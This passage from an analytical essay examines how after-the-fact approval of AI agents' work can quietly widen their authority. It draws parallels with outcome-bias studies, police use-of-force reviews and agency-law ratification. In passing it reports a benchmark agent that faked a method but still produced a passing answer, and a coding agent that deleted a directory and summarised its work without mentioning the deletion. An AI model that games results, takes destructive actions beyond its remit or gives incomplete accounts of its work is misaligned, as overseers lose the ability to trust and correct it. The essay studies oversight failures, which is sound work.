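In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did something beyond the required check, but often it couldn't have exposed the defect, such as rerunning the example they had been given. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the problem, because the balance should have been zero. In five attempts, participants produced evidence of a defect but didn't realise what it meant.

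The study can't isolate the effect of the result, because the visible failures came with an explanation and involved different defects from the silent ones. It does show that when a check passes, people have to work out for themselves what might be wrong. Programmers who rated themselves advanced fixed 57% of the silent defects, and those who rated themselves beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven in the first group and six in the second.

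Some experienced developers rely on passing tests in their own work too. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, nearly all of whom used agents several times a week. Some treated test results as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. Relying on tests saves a lot of time and works well when the tests cover everything that matters. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, so the habit may be more or less common elsewhere.

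The fruit-fly analysis that Passi and Singh describe is a real case of a good result hiding a bad method. The lab had set the task as part of a benchmark, a standard test for comparing agents. The agent used one fly with an unusually well-labelled track to represent the group, and in effect copied its data for the others. Because the answer passed, the researchers at first believed that the agent had succeeded.

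If five flies have average speeds of 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 millimetres per second, the group's average is 10. An agent that uses only the third fly gets the right answer, while one that uses only the fifth gets the wrong answer, 14. Using a single fly is an equally bad method in both cases, much as the physician's decision was equally good whether or not the patient lived.

The team read the record of the agent's work and called the analysis "numerically right but methodologically wrong", so the good number didn't stop them from condemning the method. But they were testing agents, which gave them a reason to read the record. A biologist who only wanted the flies' speeds might have stopped at the answer. Hiding results from reviewers, one proposed remedy for outcome bias, would help such a biologist only if it also led them to examine the method.

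### Trust after visible errors

People sometimes trust a machine too little after seeing it make mistakes. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make imperfect forecasts became less willing to rely on it, and often preferred a human forecaster even after seeing the algorithm do better. This "algorithm aversion" could limit drift toward autonomy, since a single visible failure might make people withdraw permission that the agent had gained through many approvals.

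Later work suggests that people can be less forgiving of AI than of humans. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) cites findings that people may forgive a human but not a machine for the same action. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports that when one AI acted immorally, people saw AIs in general as less moral, but one person's immoral act didn't change their view of humans in general. These studies concern moral wrongs more than technical mistakes, and people may disapprove of an AI system but keep using it.

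With coding agents, the extra caution may not last. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who encountered a silent defect right after a visible failure fixed it in 12 of 24 attempts. When one correct task came in between, participants fixed the defect in 1 of 11 attempts, but this group had only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before (39%) and after (40%) a visible failure.

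Feedback may have helped more. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, including defects they had missed. They fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them check more thoroughly. Practice could also explain the improvement. Participants' average confidence hardly changed.

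People develop algorithm aversion only when they see an algorithm make an error. They don't see one when an unsound action ends well, so aversion can lower their trust after harmful actions while lucky ones still raise it.

### Outcomes and judgments of artificial agents

The most direct test of whether outcome bias affects after-the-fact approval would show reviewers the same action by a working AI agent with different results. No published experiment appears to have done this. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) predicts that people will judge the ability and integrity of an AI agent that gives advice by the outcome, even when luck and their own choices helped to produce it. For example, if students receive identical advice from an agent and then get different grades, their grades shouldn't change their opinion of the agent, but the paper predicts that they will.

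In the closest experiment, Stuart and Kneer (2021, *Guilty Artificial Minds*) told 513 people a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Then either heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill, or a dry season left many people seriously ill.

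People's ratings of how wrong the action was depended mostly on what Jarvis knew, and the result made little difference. But people blamed the robot less when its action caused harm than when it didn't, which is the opposite of outcome bias. Stuart and Kneer hadn't expected this. With only about 43 people per version, the difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when it didn't.

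Blame also differs from approval. A farm manager might decide a robot deserves no blame for a poisoned water supply and still never let it choose a fertiliser again. But the finding is a reason not to assume people judge artificial agents exactly as they judge physicians. Stuart and Kneer suspect that when a robot causes harm, people look for a human to hold responsible instead. When an AI agent does damage, that human may be the reviewer, who chose the agent and gave it the task.

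## What police use-of-force reviews show

Reviewers at the FBI and in the police departments of Baltimore and Seattle hardly ever found fault with uses of force, even though the force had often injured someone. If they had mainly followed outcomes, they would have been stricter. A police supervisor who reviews an officer's use of force is also judging a colleague, whereas the participants in the experiments above had no tie to the physicians, gamblers or robots they judged.

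### How police review force

The officer who used the force usually writes the first account. In Seattle around 2010, a sergeant summarised the officers' statements and passed the file up to a lieutenant, a precinct captain and a bureau commander. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Investigation of the Seattle Police Department* (2011), each reviewer could tick one of two boxes to indicate that the force appeared to be within guidelines or that the incident required further review.

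*In 150 shootings, the FBI deemed its agents faultless*, a 2013 New York Times investigation also carried by the Anchorage Daily News, describes how the FBI separates investigating shootings from judging them. A team from the Inspection Division interviews witnesses, studies the medical and ballistics reports and writes a narrative. A panel of senior officials in Washington then decides whether the shooting complied with FBI policy.

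In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that courts must judge an officer's use of force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without "the 20/20 vision of hindsight". FLETC, the federal government's police training body, teaches officers this passage. The test is close to asking whether an action was unsound, since both depend on what the officer could have known at the time.

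The test is also lenient. Officers often have to decide in a split second, and FLETC's *Part II*, a lesson on the hindsight rule, explains that their choice only has to fall within a range of reasonable ones. A shooting that a better officer would have avoided may therefore be lawful. Police departments can set stricter rules, as Seattle later did.

How far back a reviewer looks can decide the case. In 2016 an officer near Houston, Roberto Felix, stopped Ashtian Barnes over suspected toll violations. When Barnes's car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill, and two seconds later he fired into the car, killing Barnes. The lower courts considered only those two seconds and ruled for Felix because an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach and told courts to consider any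 relevant events that led up to the shooting. It did not decide whether courts should hold it against an officer that he created the danger himself.

A similar question arises in the checkout case. A reviewer who considers only the moment of the deletion sees a clash between two sets of files that the agent had to resolve somehow. Looking further back, the reviewer sees that the agent's own fix caused the clash, and may ask why it didn't try a different fix.

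### The FBI's record

From 1993 to early 2011, FBI agents fatally shot about 70 people and wounded about 80 others. The FBI found all of these shootings justified, according to internal records described in the Anchorage Daily News. The records cover 289 deliberate shootings, many of which injured no one. Reviewers faulted five of the 289, under a policy that allowed deadly force when agents feared for their own or their colleagues' lives.

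No bullet hit anyone in those five shootings. They included a warning shot, a shot at a weapon lying on the ground and shots that two FBI agents fired while chasing fugitives. In another case, an FBI agent fired at a safe during a demonstration, and flying debris cut some onlookers. A typical punishment was a letter of censure.

Reviewers faulted the harmless shootings rather than the ones that hurt people, which is the opposite of what outcome bias would lead them to do. But the harmless shootings were also easier to fault. A shot at a safe plainly violates a policy that allows shooting only when life is in danger, so reviewers can condemn it without questioning anyone's fear. When an FBI agent shoots a person, reviewers have to decide whether the agent had reason to feel threatened, and the agent is often the main witness.

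The FBI did later fault a shot that hit someone in Queens, New York, in 2012, and it tried to fire the agent responsible. The journalist Charlie Savage, who co-wrote the investigation, notes that this was the only such finding in the two decades after the FBI overhauled its reviews in 1993. In another case, which Savage reported in 2016, the FBI called the killing of a man justified but faulted a shot at his tyre.

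Careful reviewers could have produced this spotless record, but only if FBI agents very rarely shot people improperly. If each of 150 shootings had a 1% chance of being improper, reviewers who caught every improper one would have a 22% chance of finding none. That figure falls to about 5% if each shooting had a 2% chance of being improper, and to below 1 in 2,000 if each had a 5% chance.

Current and former FBI officials say this is the case. They say that city police officers are usually younger than FBI agents, with less training and experience, and that the FBI mostly uses force in planned operations, where its agents arrive in overwhelming numbers and leave less room for confusion. They add that the Justice Department's inspector general and its Civil Rights Division oversee the reviews, and that local prosecutors can bring charges. Samuel Walker, a professor of criminal justice who studies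 internal police investigations, called the number of improper shootings the FBI had found "suspiciously low".

An independent inquiry into the same shootings could help settle the matter, but in most cases the FBI's own inquiry was the only official one.

### The shooting of Joseph Schultz

One of the few shootings that outsiders examined took place in Maryland in March 2002. FBI agents were looking for a bank robbery suspect, whom they expected to find wearing a white baseball cap in a red car driven by a red-haired woman. Joseph Schultz, who was 20, happened to be wearing a white cap, and his red-haired girlfriend was driving him home in a red car. The agents forced the car to the side of the road. Within seconds, one of them, Christopher Braga, shot Schultz in the face.

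In *Schultz v. Braga*, Judge Traxler (2006) accepted that the FBI agents had reasonably mistaken Schultz for an armed and dangerous suspect. He followed the rule against hindsight and disregarded what they learned afterwards, so the mistake did not count against Braga.

Braga and Schultz disagreed about how Schultz had moved. Braga said Schultz ignored repeated orders to show his hands and leaned towards the middle of the car, as if reaching for a gun. Schultz said his hands were up and he was moving towards the door because another FBI agent had ordered him to unlock it. That agent confirmed giving the order but said he had addressed it to the driver. Braga said he never heard the order.

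According to the Anchorage Daily News, the narrative written for the FBI's panel did not cite Schultz's statement or mention that anyone disagreed about how he had moved. But it spent a full page on the car's apparent attempt to escape, describing the car as having "rapidly accelerated" and quoting an estimate that it stopped about 100 yards from an intersection. A county police detective pointed out that the car was in a merge lane, where drivers need to accelerate. A crash specialist hired for Schultz's lawsuit estimated its top speed at 12 miles per hour, and an FBI sketch placed the broken window glass less than 50 yards from the intersection.

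One panel member said that after reading the materials he could not picture any imminent danger. The others voted to find the shooting justified, citing all the circumstances, including the high risk of the stop. They may have reasoned sensibly from what they had read, but the narrative made the car look like a fugitive's and gave only Braga's side of the most important question.

The appeals court refused to give Braga immunity from Schultz's lawsuit because a trial was needed to establish what had happened. At that stage the court had to view the facts in the light most favourable to Schultz, so it did not decide whether Braga had broken the law. A grand jury declined to indict him. The FBI paid $1.3 million in 2007 to settle the case.

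FBI review teams also typically left earlier shootings out of their reports. Braga had been involved in a shooting in 2000 that the FBI had found justified, but an expert hired by Schultz's side portrayed it as questionable. Judging each case separately protects officers from prejudice, but it makes a pattern of doubtful cases harder to see.

Outside inquiries sometimes support the FBI. After FBI agents killed Luqman Ameen Abdullah during a raid near Detroit in 2009, a Muslim advocacy group suspected that the agents had shot their own dog and planted a gun to cover up what happened. The Michigan attorney general's office found evidence that supported the agents' account, including bullet fragments in the dog consistent with a handgun, not the agents' rifles.

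### Baltimore and Seattle

City police departments use force much more often than the FBI shoots people, so their records cover more cases. Baltimore's police recorded 2,818 uses of force in nearly six years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Investigation of the Baltimore City Police Department* (2016). The police department investigated ten of them because of concerns raised in its internal review, and found one excessive. The ten would not include investigations that began with a complaint from the public.

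Federal investigators examined Baltimore's files on deadly force and a random sample of more than 800 other cases. They concluded that the city's officers had a pattern of using excessive force. This finding doesn't give a rate, so it can't be used to calculate what share of the excessive force Baltimore's reviewers caught.

Between January 2009 and early April 2011, Seattle police supervisors marked only five of about 1,230 force reports for further review, or about 0.4%. The U.S. Department of Justice had experts examine a random sample of the same reports, stratified to cover different kinds of force. It concluded that when Seattle officers used force, they did so unconstitutionally "nearly 20% of the time".

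The two percentages measure different things. The 0.4% is the share of reports that supervisors flagged, and they might have flagged a report because it was incomplete. The 20% is an outside estimate of how much force was excessive or unnecessary. Supervisors may also have dealt with problems without ticking the box. People in Seattle told the investigators this happened, but the investigators received no documents confirming it.

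The 20% figure is also disputed. MyNorthwest reported that Matt Hickman, who taught criminal justice at Seattle University and was trying to replicate the figure, called it "extraordinarily high". Crosscut's *City of Seattle should brush aside feds' police lawsuit threat* (2012), written partway through an attempt to replicate the finding, gives a fuller critique.

One objection is that the investigators may have given baton incidents too much weight in the total. They examined half of all baton incidents and judged 57% of that half excessive. The total would be skewed if they examined a smaller share of the other incidents and did not correct for this. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 incidents involved batons, and that 57% of those and 10% of the rest were excessive. The true overall rate would be 14.7%, but a sample of 50 baton incidents and 150 others would give about 22% without reweighting.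 The critique describes this error as likely but does not establish it.

The critique also estimated a margin of error of about five percentage points and accused the investigators of leaving out facts that favoured the officers. It argued that standard research methods, which compare an officer's force with the suspect's resistance, would give a figure nearer 2%, but the 2% came from studies of other cities. The 20% may also be too low, because the investigators relied on reports written by the officers themselves and found dozens of other suspicious cases that they could not classify, partly because the reports were so poor.

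Even the lowest estimate leaves a weak review system. Supervisors flagged five incidents, so if all five involved excessive force, the catch rate for formal review could have been no higher than this:

| Share of force that was excessive | Excessive incidents among 1,230 | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (federal estimate) | 246 | 2% |
| 15% (federal estimate less the critique's margin of error) | about 185 | 3% |
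| 2% (critique's estimate) | about 25 | 20% |

In one incident, a reviewer noticed a problem that never reached the record. An officer used a baton to hold open the mouth of a man who was hiding crack cocaine in it. Crosscut's critic pointed out that the officer had used the padded end, that the man was unhurt and that someone had counselled the officer. The U.S. Department of Justice acknowledged that the supervisor had recognised that using the baton was inappropriate. But nobody in the chain of command classed it as unreasonable force, so a later count of approvals would have included it.

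Approvals also accumulated without anyone examining them together. Thirty-one officers used force at least ten times during the period, and only one received any administrative review. One officer's seventh use of force in about six months triggered an automatic warning in March 2010. The department took almost seven months to respond, during which the officer used force six more times. Frequent use of force isn't necessarily excessive, since some officers work in more dangerous places.

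Federal investigators concluded that Seattle had "tacitly allowed" excessive force by failing to supervise it. This resembles approval creep, because officers kept a freedom nobody had decided to give them. But the investigators did not test whether approving one use of force made an officer more likely to use force again.

### Why reviewers cleared harmful acts

Outcome bias alone can't explain why police reviewers cleared so many cases in which someone was hurt. We can't rule out that it influenced them, because none of these records compares the same act with different results. Supervisors may also have seen a case as a success if the police arrested the suspect and no officer was hurt, even though the suspect went to hospital.

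The explanation most favourable to the reviewers is that they correctly applied a lenient law. That could account for much of the FBI's record, but it is less convincing for Seattle, where the federal experts also judged force by the constitutional standard and reached very different conclusions.

Dependence on the officer's account helps explain the Schultz verdict. In Seattle, sergeants often relied on the statements of the officers involved and failed to interview other witnesses. Officers' reports described suspects in stock phrases, such as "took a fighting stance". But one-sided reports can't be the whole explanation in Seattle, because the federal experts found excessive force by reading those same reports. If the experts were right, Seattle's supervisors missed or excused problems visible in the reports.

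Some supervisors may have lacked the time or training to notice problems. Sergeants had no clear guidance on how to investigate uses of force, and a single bureau commander had to review about 500 reports a year. The U.S. Department of Justice called senior officers' review "almost a rubber stamp" of the sergeant's conclusion. These findings fit the view that reviewers' attention and information matter more than the timing of the review.

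Loyalty and fear of legal liability are also plausible motives. A finding of fault can damage a colleague's career and help an injured person sue the department. The evidence for these motives is mostly indirect, though reviewers outside an organisation have sometimes been stricter than those inside it. After an FBI sniper killed a woman during a standoff at Ruby Ridge, Idaho, in 1992, the FBI judged the shot justified. The Justice Department later reviewed it and called it improper, according to Savage.

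### Seattle's Force Review Board

In 2012 Seattle accepted a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement to reform its police. Under the decree, a Force Review Board examines the most serious uses of force and some less serious ones. Its voting members are police employees from patrol, training, investigations and policy. The civilian who heads the city's police misconduct office can observe.

The board was much more willing to find fault than the old chain of command. In the summer of 2015, it referred nearly 13% of its cases to the misconduct office as possible policy violations, according to *Monitor Finds Seattle Police Department’s Force Review Board in Initial Compliance*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington. The press release contrasts this with the old chain of command's five referrals out of 1,230. The comparison is uneven because the board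 saw more serious cases overall and applied new rules. Still, the police employees on the board were now regularly questioning other officers' use of force.

Seattle's Office of Inspector General later studied how the board reached its decisions. For the *Force Review Board Assessment* (2019), its staff watched the board discuss eight cases and interviewed 18 current and former members. They rated every discussion adequate or better and praised members' preparation and willingness to disagree. Eight cases is a small sample, and members may have behaved differently with observers in the room.

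In four of the eight cases, board members speculated about what officers had been thinking. In one, a suspected shoplifter had knelt with raised hands, but officers took the suspect down anyway, and the suspect's head hit the pavement. Members discussed at length whether the suspect might belong to a larger shoplifting ring and whether the officers had meant to be gentler, though the officers had written neither in their statements. Members eventually returned to the statements each time, and the inspector general found that the board had based no formal decision on guesswork.

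The board was sometimes more lenient than an officer's own commander. In one case, four officers mistook an elderly homeowner for an intruder, handcuffed the person, and used control holds while the person cried out about an injured shoulder. The precinct captain wanted to tell the officers that they could use discretion about handcuffing. The board disagreed, and also rejected a review of whether training should change.

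Some board members admitted they "hold back" from discussions likely to lead to a misconduct referral for a minor violation. One had raised an officer's actions to draw a general lesson, but the discussion led to a referral, and the member said this would make such discussions less likely in future. Members said they would still refer serious misconduct, and the inspector general saw them do so. The federal officials and the court-appointed monitor who reviewed the assessment thought the board would talk more candidly if it did not have to refer minor violations.

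The board also had trouble getting others to act on its advice. It made 294 recommendations in about 16 months, and recipients reported carrying out 210. When the inspector general checked 28 of those, the department could document only 13. In 2018 the board twice criticised specialist investigators' interviews after serious uses of force, once because the investigators had not consistently asked officers exactly why they shot. It raised much the same problem in May 2019.

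Seattle's use of force did improve. *SPD Found in “Initial Compliance” on Use of Force* (Seattle City Council, 2017) reported that the monitor had found it to be "by and large, reasonable, necessary, proportional". In its request to end the decree, the City of Seattle (2025) said that serious force had fallen by 60% between the federal investigation and 2017, and that the monitor had found more than 99% of force to comply with policy. That 99% is also an approval rate, but it came from an outside reviewer.

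The improvement can't be credited to the board alone, because Seattle also changed its policies, training and supervision. The department still broke its own rules at times during the 2020 protests, including those on how supervisors review force. The Columbian's *Seattle police killings rose under federal oversight according to data analysis* reports a less favourable trend for killings, although the academics consulted disagreed about how to measure police violence.

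Federal oversight of the Seattle police ended on 3 September 2025, when a judge found that they had complied with every requirement for more than two years and closed the case (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Order Granting City of Seattle’s Motion to Terminate Consent Decree*, 2025). The city's inspector general has taken over the monitor's role, according to The Columbian's *Seattle police use of force nears all time lows*.

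### Which causes apply to AI agents

People who review their own AI agents also depend on the agent's account of what it did. The checkout agent wrote the summary that the developer read, much as a police officer writes the first report. But the developer can often check the summary against a log of the agent's commands, a fuller record than Schultz's reviewers had. A developer who doesn't check may do what Seattle's board did and assume the agent acted with good reason, for example that it looked for a copy before deleting the directory.

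A full log helps only if someone reads it carefully. Seattle police supervisors approved reports in which outsiders found excessive force, and the bureau commander had to review only about two reports per working day. A developer who supervises several agents may have many more actions to review.

Courts make allowances for police officers because they face danger and have to decide in seconds. Those reasons mostly don't apply to AI agents. A coding agent that is about to delete a directory, for example, can usually stop and ask for approval. An organisation could still end up with an equally lenient standard if it accepts any action that worked.

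Developers also have less reason to protect an AI agent than a colleague whose career is at stake, though they may still want to protect themselves. The police records provide little evidence about self-protection, since the supervisors were usually judging force that someone else had used. The board members' reluctance to speak suggests that consequences matter. A developer loses little by flagging an agent's mistake, unless managers blame whoever was running the agent.

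Liability is more likely to affect companies than individual developers. A firm whose AI agent deleted a customer's data might avoid writing down that the deletion was reckless, in case the customer sued. Someone reviewing an agent's work on a private project doesn't have that worry.

In police reviews, the person who was hurt usually had no say in the verdict, and the same can happen with AI agents. The checkout developer sees a working page and a finished task. If a colleague had edited the deleted files by hand, that work is lost, and the colleague may not know that a review took place.

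## How the law turns approval of one act into authority for the next

Under agency law, which governs people and firms that act for others, a principal (the person or firm being acted for) who keeps tolerating unauthorised acts can end up authorising the next one. This applies to situations like the one in Seattle's police department. The main US rules are in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of judge-made law. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it.

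A legal agent has actual authority to do something if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it done. This authority covers both the job and the small steps it requires. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), someone told to drive a package across the country may also buy fuel on the principal's behalf.

### How ratification works

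Suppose a furniture workshop's buyer may spend up to $5,000 per order, and the owner has told the sawmill about this limit. The buyer orders $8,000 of oak and wrongly tells the sawmill that the owner has agreed.

The buyer has no actual authority to place this order. The buyer would have apparent authority only if something the owner said or did led the sawmill to reasonably believe the buyer was authorized. Here the sawmill's belief came from the buyer alone, so the owner can refuse the order.

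The owner can also ratify it. Ratification has three steps:

1. Someone acts on a principal's behalf, or claims to, without authority.
2. The principal learns the material facts and assents, either in words or through conduct that reasonably implies consent.
3. The law treats the act as if the principal had authorised it from the start.

If the owner hears about the oak and tells the sawmill to go ahead, the workshop owes $8,000 and the sawmill owes the oak, just as if the owner had approved the order on the day the buyer placed it.

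A principal can ratify an act through conduct alone. The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* (2025), lets jurors infer approval when a principal learns of an unauthorised act and voluntarily keeps the benefits. So an owner who makes tables from the oak has probably ratified the order without saying anything. Silence alone can also count as approval if the principal has reason to know that others will take it for consent.

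Other courts are stricter about what counts as ratification. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification* (2025), a model instruction for federal juries in the western United States, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve. South African law may protect principals most. According to DeMott's *Ratification*, a principal's conduct counts as ratification there only if it has no other reasonable interpretation.

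### What an approval covers

DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains the limits on ratification as a compromise between binding the principal only to what they really consented to and being fair to the outsider who dealt with the legal agent.

Real consent requires knowledge, as DeMott illustrates with *Siener v. Zeff*, a Colorado case. George Siener was injured in a car accident and hired a lawyer to sue the other driver. The lawyer settled with the driver's insurer for $25,000 without Siener's permission, cashed the cheque and ran off with the money. Siener then claimed and kept $25,000 from a state fund for clients of dishonest lawyers. The insurer argued that by doing so he had ratified the settlement and could no longer sue.

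The trial court agreed, but the Colorado Court of Appeals reversed its decision in *Siener v. Zeff* (2008). It held that the trial court first had to establish whether Siener knew that taking the fund's money would mean accepting the settlement. Nothing in the fund's rules or paperwork told him so, he had no lawyer at the time, and he had written on the claim form that he never agreed to settle. The appeals court did not find that he had rejected the settlement, but sent the question back to the trial court.

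By this standard, a developer who accepts an AI agent's work after reading a summary that omits a deletion has not approved the deletion. The Colorado court noted, however, that a principal may ratify an act after learning enough that a reasonable person would have investigated further. A developer who read in the summary that the agent had "rebuilt" a directory would have a weaker excuse for not asking what happened to the old one.

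The principal must also assent to a particular act. DeMott writes that open-ended consent is ineffective, so an owner would not ratify the oak order by thanking the buyer for all her work that month.

Most of the remaining limits protect the outsider. An owner who ratifies the oak order generally has to take all of it, and has to answer for any false statements the buyer made to get it, but Dutch law sometimes requires the outsider to accept a partial ratification. The owner must also act in time. In the United States, the owner can no longer ratify once the sawmill has withdrawn, whereas in England the owner can still ratify after the sawmill tries to withdraw. German law lets the outsider demand an answer, and treats two weeks of silence as a refusal.

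### Choosing once the result is known

These time limits matter because the principal can wait to see how the deal turns out. DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option, whose holder can decide whether to go through with a transaction once market conditions are known.

Suppose the oak is worth $8,000 when the buyer orders it. By the time the owner finds out, it is equally likely to be worth $9,000 or $7,000. If the owner had approved the order beforehand, the workshop would gain $1,000 half the time and lose $1,000 half the time, for an average of zero. An owner who can still choose will ratify after a rise and refuse after a fall, so the average gain is

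0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500

The sawmill loses the same amount, because it has to sell the oak below the market price if the price rises and is left with the oak if it falls.

An owner who chooses this way is judging the oak rather than the buyer, so the choice doesn't show outcome bias. But it would be a mistake to treat the ratified orders as evidence of the buyer's judgment. If the buyer placed 100 such orders at random, the owner would ratify about 50, and every one of those would have made money. Someone who looked only at those orders would think the buyer was good at timing the market.

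The option is less useful when an action can't be undone. The owner can refuse oak that the sawmill hasn't delivered. But if an agent has deleted a developer's data and no copy exists, refusing to approve the deletion won't restore the data, and the developer can only decide what to do next.

### Accepting an act to avoid a greater loss

A principal may ratify an act they wish had never happened. DeMott points out that they may do so because they need to avoid a greater loss, without intending to excuse the legal agent.

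In the United States, ratification normally does excuse the legal agent. The principal gives up any claim against them for exceeding their authority, and they can collect any commission they are owed. But the legal agent isn't excused when the principal ratifies only to avoid a loss. DeMott cites an example from the Restatement in which a legal agent lends out the principal's money without permission and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal files a claim in the bankruptcy to recover what they can. Filing the claim treats the loan as the principal's own, but the legal agent remains liable for having made it.

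This exception can be narrow. In *Chong v. Mardirossian Akaragian LLP*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in January 2026, a law firm had agreed to settle a client's injury claim for $6,015,000 without his specific consent. The client dismissed the firm, accepted the settlement anyway, and then disputed the firm's 45% fee. He said he had no realistic alternative to accepting.

The court ruled for the firm. Ratification clears a legal agent of liability only if it is "truly voluntary", and the client's was, because he had a capable new lawyer and could have repudiated the settlement and gone to trial. The settlement also brought him a large gain, so he was not accepting it to limit a loss the firm had caused.

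The developer in the checkout case is more like the lender, because they accepted the work partly to avoid losing an afternoon. French and Belgian law allow a principal to ratify an act while expressly reserving their claims against the legal agent. A developer who simply accepts the work records no such reservation, so anyone who reads the log later can't tell whether the developer thought the act was right or thought it was too late to change.

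### From several approvals to standing authority

A pattern of ratifying orders above the buyer's limit can raise that limit, but ratifying a single order doesn't. The owner has accepted $8,000 of oak, but the next order above $5,000 will still be unauthorised.

Suppose the buyer places two more orders of about $8,000 with the same sawmill. Each time, the owner learns the price, pays the invoice and says nothing about the limit. After the buyer places a fourth order, the price of oak falls and the owner wants to refuse the order.

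The owner may no longer be able to. DeMott quotes two comments from the Restatement that explain why. The first concerns actual authority, which depends on what the buyer could reasonably believe. Under that comment, it is relevant that the principal knew of similar past acts and went along with them without objecting. After three such orders, the buyer has some reason to think that the owner no longer cares about the limit for oak.

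The second comment concerns apparent authority, which depends on what the sawmill could reasonably believe. A principal's inaction creates apparent authority if it gives an outsider reasonable grounds to think the principal is deliberately accepting the legal agent's actions. The sawmill knew about the limit and has now seen the workshop pay three invoices that exceeded it.

If either argument succeeds, the workshop has to pay for the fourth order even though the owner never approved it. The owner can also no longer wait before deciding whether to accept the order, because it was binding from the moment the buyer placed it.

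| | Ratifying one order | Acquiescing in several |
|---|---|---|
| Orders covered | That order | Similar future orders |
| When the owner chooses | After seeing how the order turned out | Possibly never |
| Main question for a court | Did the owner knowingly accept this order? | What could the buyer or the sawmill reasonably believe? |
| How the owner can prevent it | Refuse the order | Object, and restate the limit to both |

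This is the closest legal parallel to approval creep, because the owner never decided that a higher limit was a good idea.

The effect is limited because past acquiescence is only evidence of what someone could reasonably believe. Three orders for oak at $8,000 would hardly justify believing that a fourth at $40,000, or the purchase of a van, was authorized. A second sawmill that had never heard of the earlier orders couldn't rely on them. The owner could also have prevented the problem by writing with each payment that the workshop would accept this order but the limit still applied.

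The owner's knowledge also matters, though perhaps more for one kind of authority than the other. Suppose a bookkeeper paid the three invoices and the owner never saw them. The buyer would then get little help from the first comment, which depends on what the principal knew. The sawmill might still have a case, because it saw only that the workshop kept paying. So a firm could give an outsider grounds to believe the buyer had permission, even if no one with the power to grant that permission had considered it.

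Authority that comes from a pattern is also harder to end than to create. To end the buyer's actual authority, the owner has to notify the buyer. But under the Restatement, this doesn't by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the sawmill can no longer reasonably believe the buyer is authorized. If the owner tells the buyer to stop but doesn't tell the sawmill, the workshop may have to pay for a fifth order. This fits the third premise of the drift argument, that people widen permission more easily than they withdraw it.

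The legal test concerns what the owner's behaviour conveyed to others, whether or not the earlier orders were wise. Three reckless purchases that the owner knew about could therefore create as much authority as three careful ones. People who hold the earned-trust view could reply that the law draws a sensible inference, since silence usually does mean consent. This is a fair point about what the owner wanted, because an owner who was unhappy with the orders would probably have objected.

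Agency law therefore supports the claim that approvals can become authority, but it provides no evidence of how often reviewers approve things they shouldn't. The rules come from disputes that reached a court, and those cases don't show how many owners avoided a dispute by restating the limit after the first order.

### How the US government limits ratification

A government has more reason than a furniture workshop to stop authority from growing this way, because its employees spend public money. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the US Supreme Court held that anyone who deals with the federal government takes the risk that an official lacks the authority they appear to have. A supplier that the government has paid for three unauthorised orders is therefore in a much weaker position than the sawmill.

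The government can still ratify an unauthorised purchase. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Ratification of unauthorized commitments* (2026) gives this power to the head of the contracting activity, the part of an agency that manages its contracts, who can delegate it no lower than the chief of a contracting office. An employee who makes an unauthorised purchase therefore can't settle the matter by persuading a supervisor to accept the goods.

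The ratifying official must also have the power to make such a contract, and has to confirm several other things:

- The government has received a benefit, or will receive one.
- The contract would have been proper if an authorised officer had made it.
- A contracting officer has found the price fair and reasonable.
- The contracting officer recommends payment and, in most cases, a lawyer agrees.
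- Money is available now and was available when the employee made the commitment.
- The ratification complies with any further limits the agency has set.

Only the first of these is mainly about the outcome. Several of the others would stop an official from approving a purchase just because it proved useful. For example, an official could not approve the purchase of a laptop that works perfectly if the agency had no money for it on the day an employee ordered it.

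Under the regulation, agencies should also try to prevent the need for ratifications, and may not use the procedure "in a manner that encourages such commitments". By paying each time and giving the buyer no reason to stop, the workshop's owner did roughly what the regulation forbids.

According to a comparison of the old and new texts by the law firm Crowell & Moring, a government-wide overhaul of the regulation replaces that warning with a brief instruction to avoid the need for ratifications, but keeps the senior official and most of the conditions. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 1* has required military contracting officers to use the new text since 1 February 2026. The overhaul as a whole entered formal rulemaking in June, Wakeman (2026) reported in *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules*.

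Review by a separate official can still be lenient. The ratifying official works for the same agency, which may already be using the goods, and refusing could leave a supplier unpaid. The FBI's panels were also separate from the agents who fired, and they found nearly every shooting justified. But the procurement rule does ensure that someone other than the person who exceeded the limit decides each case and records the decision, and that the decision doesn't change the limit.

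### Whether any of this applies to AI agents

An AI agent is not a legal agent. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two "persons" who both consent to it. A person here is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and duties, including a company. A comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, and treats a malfunctioning program like any other faulty tool.

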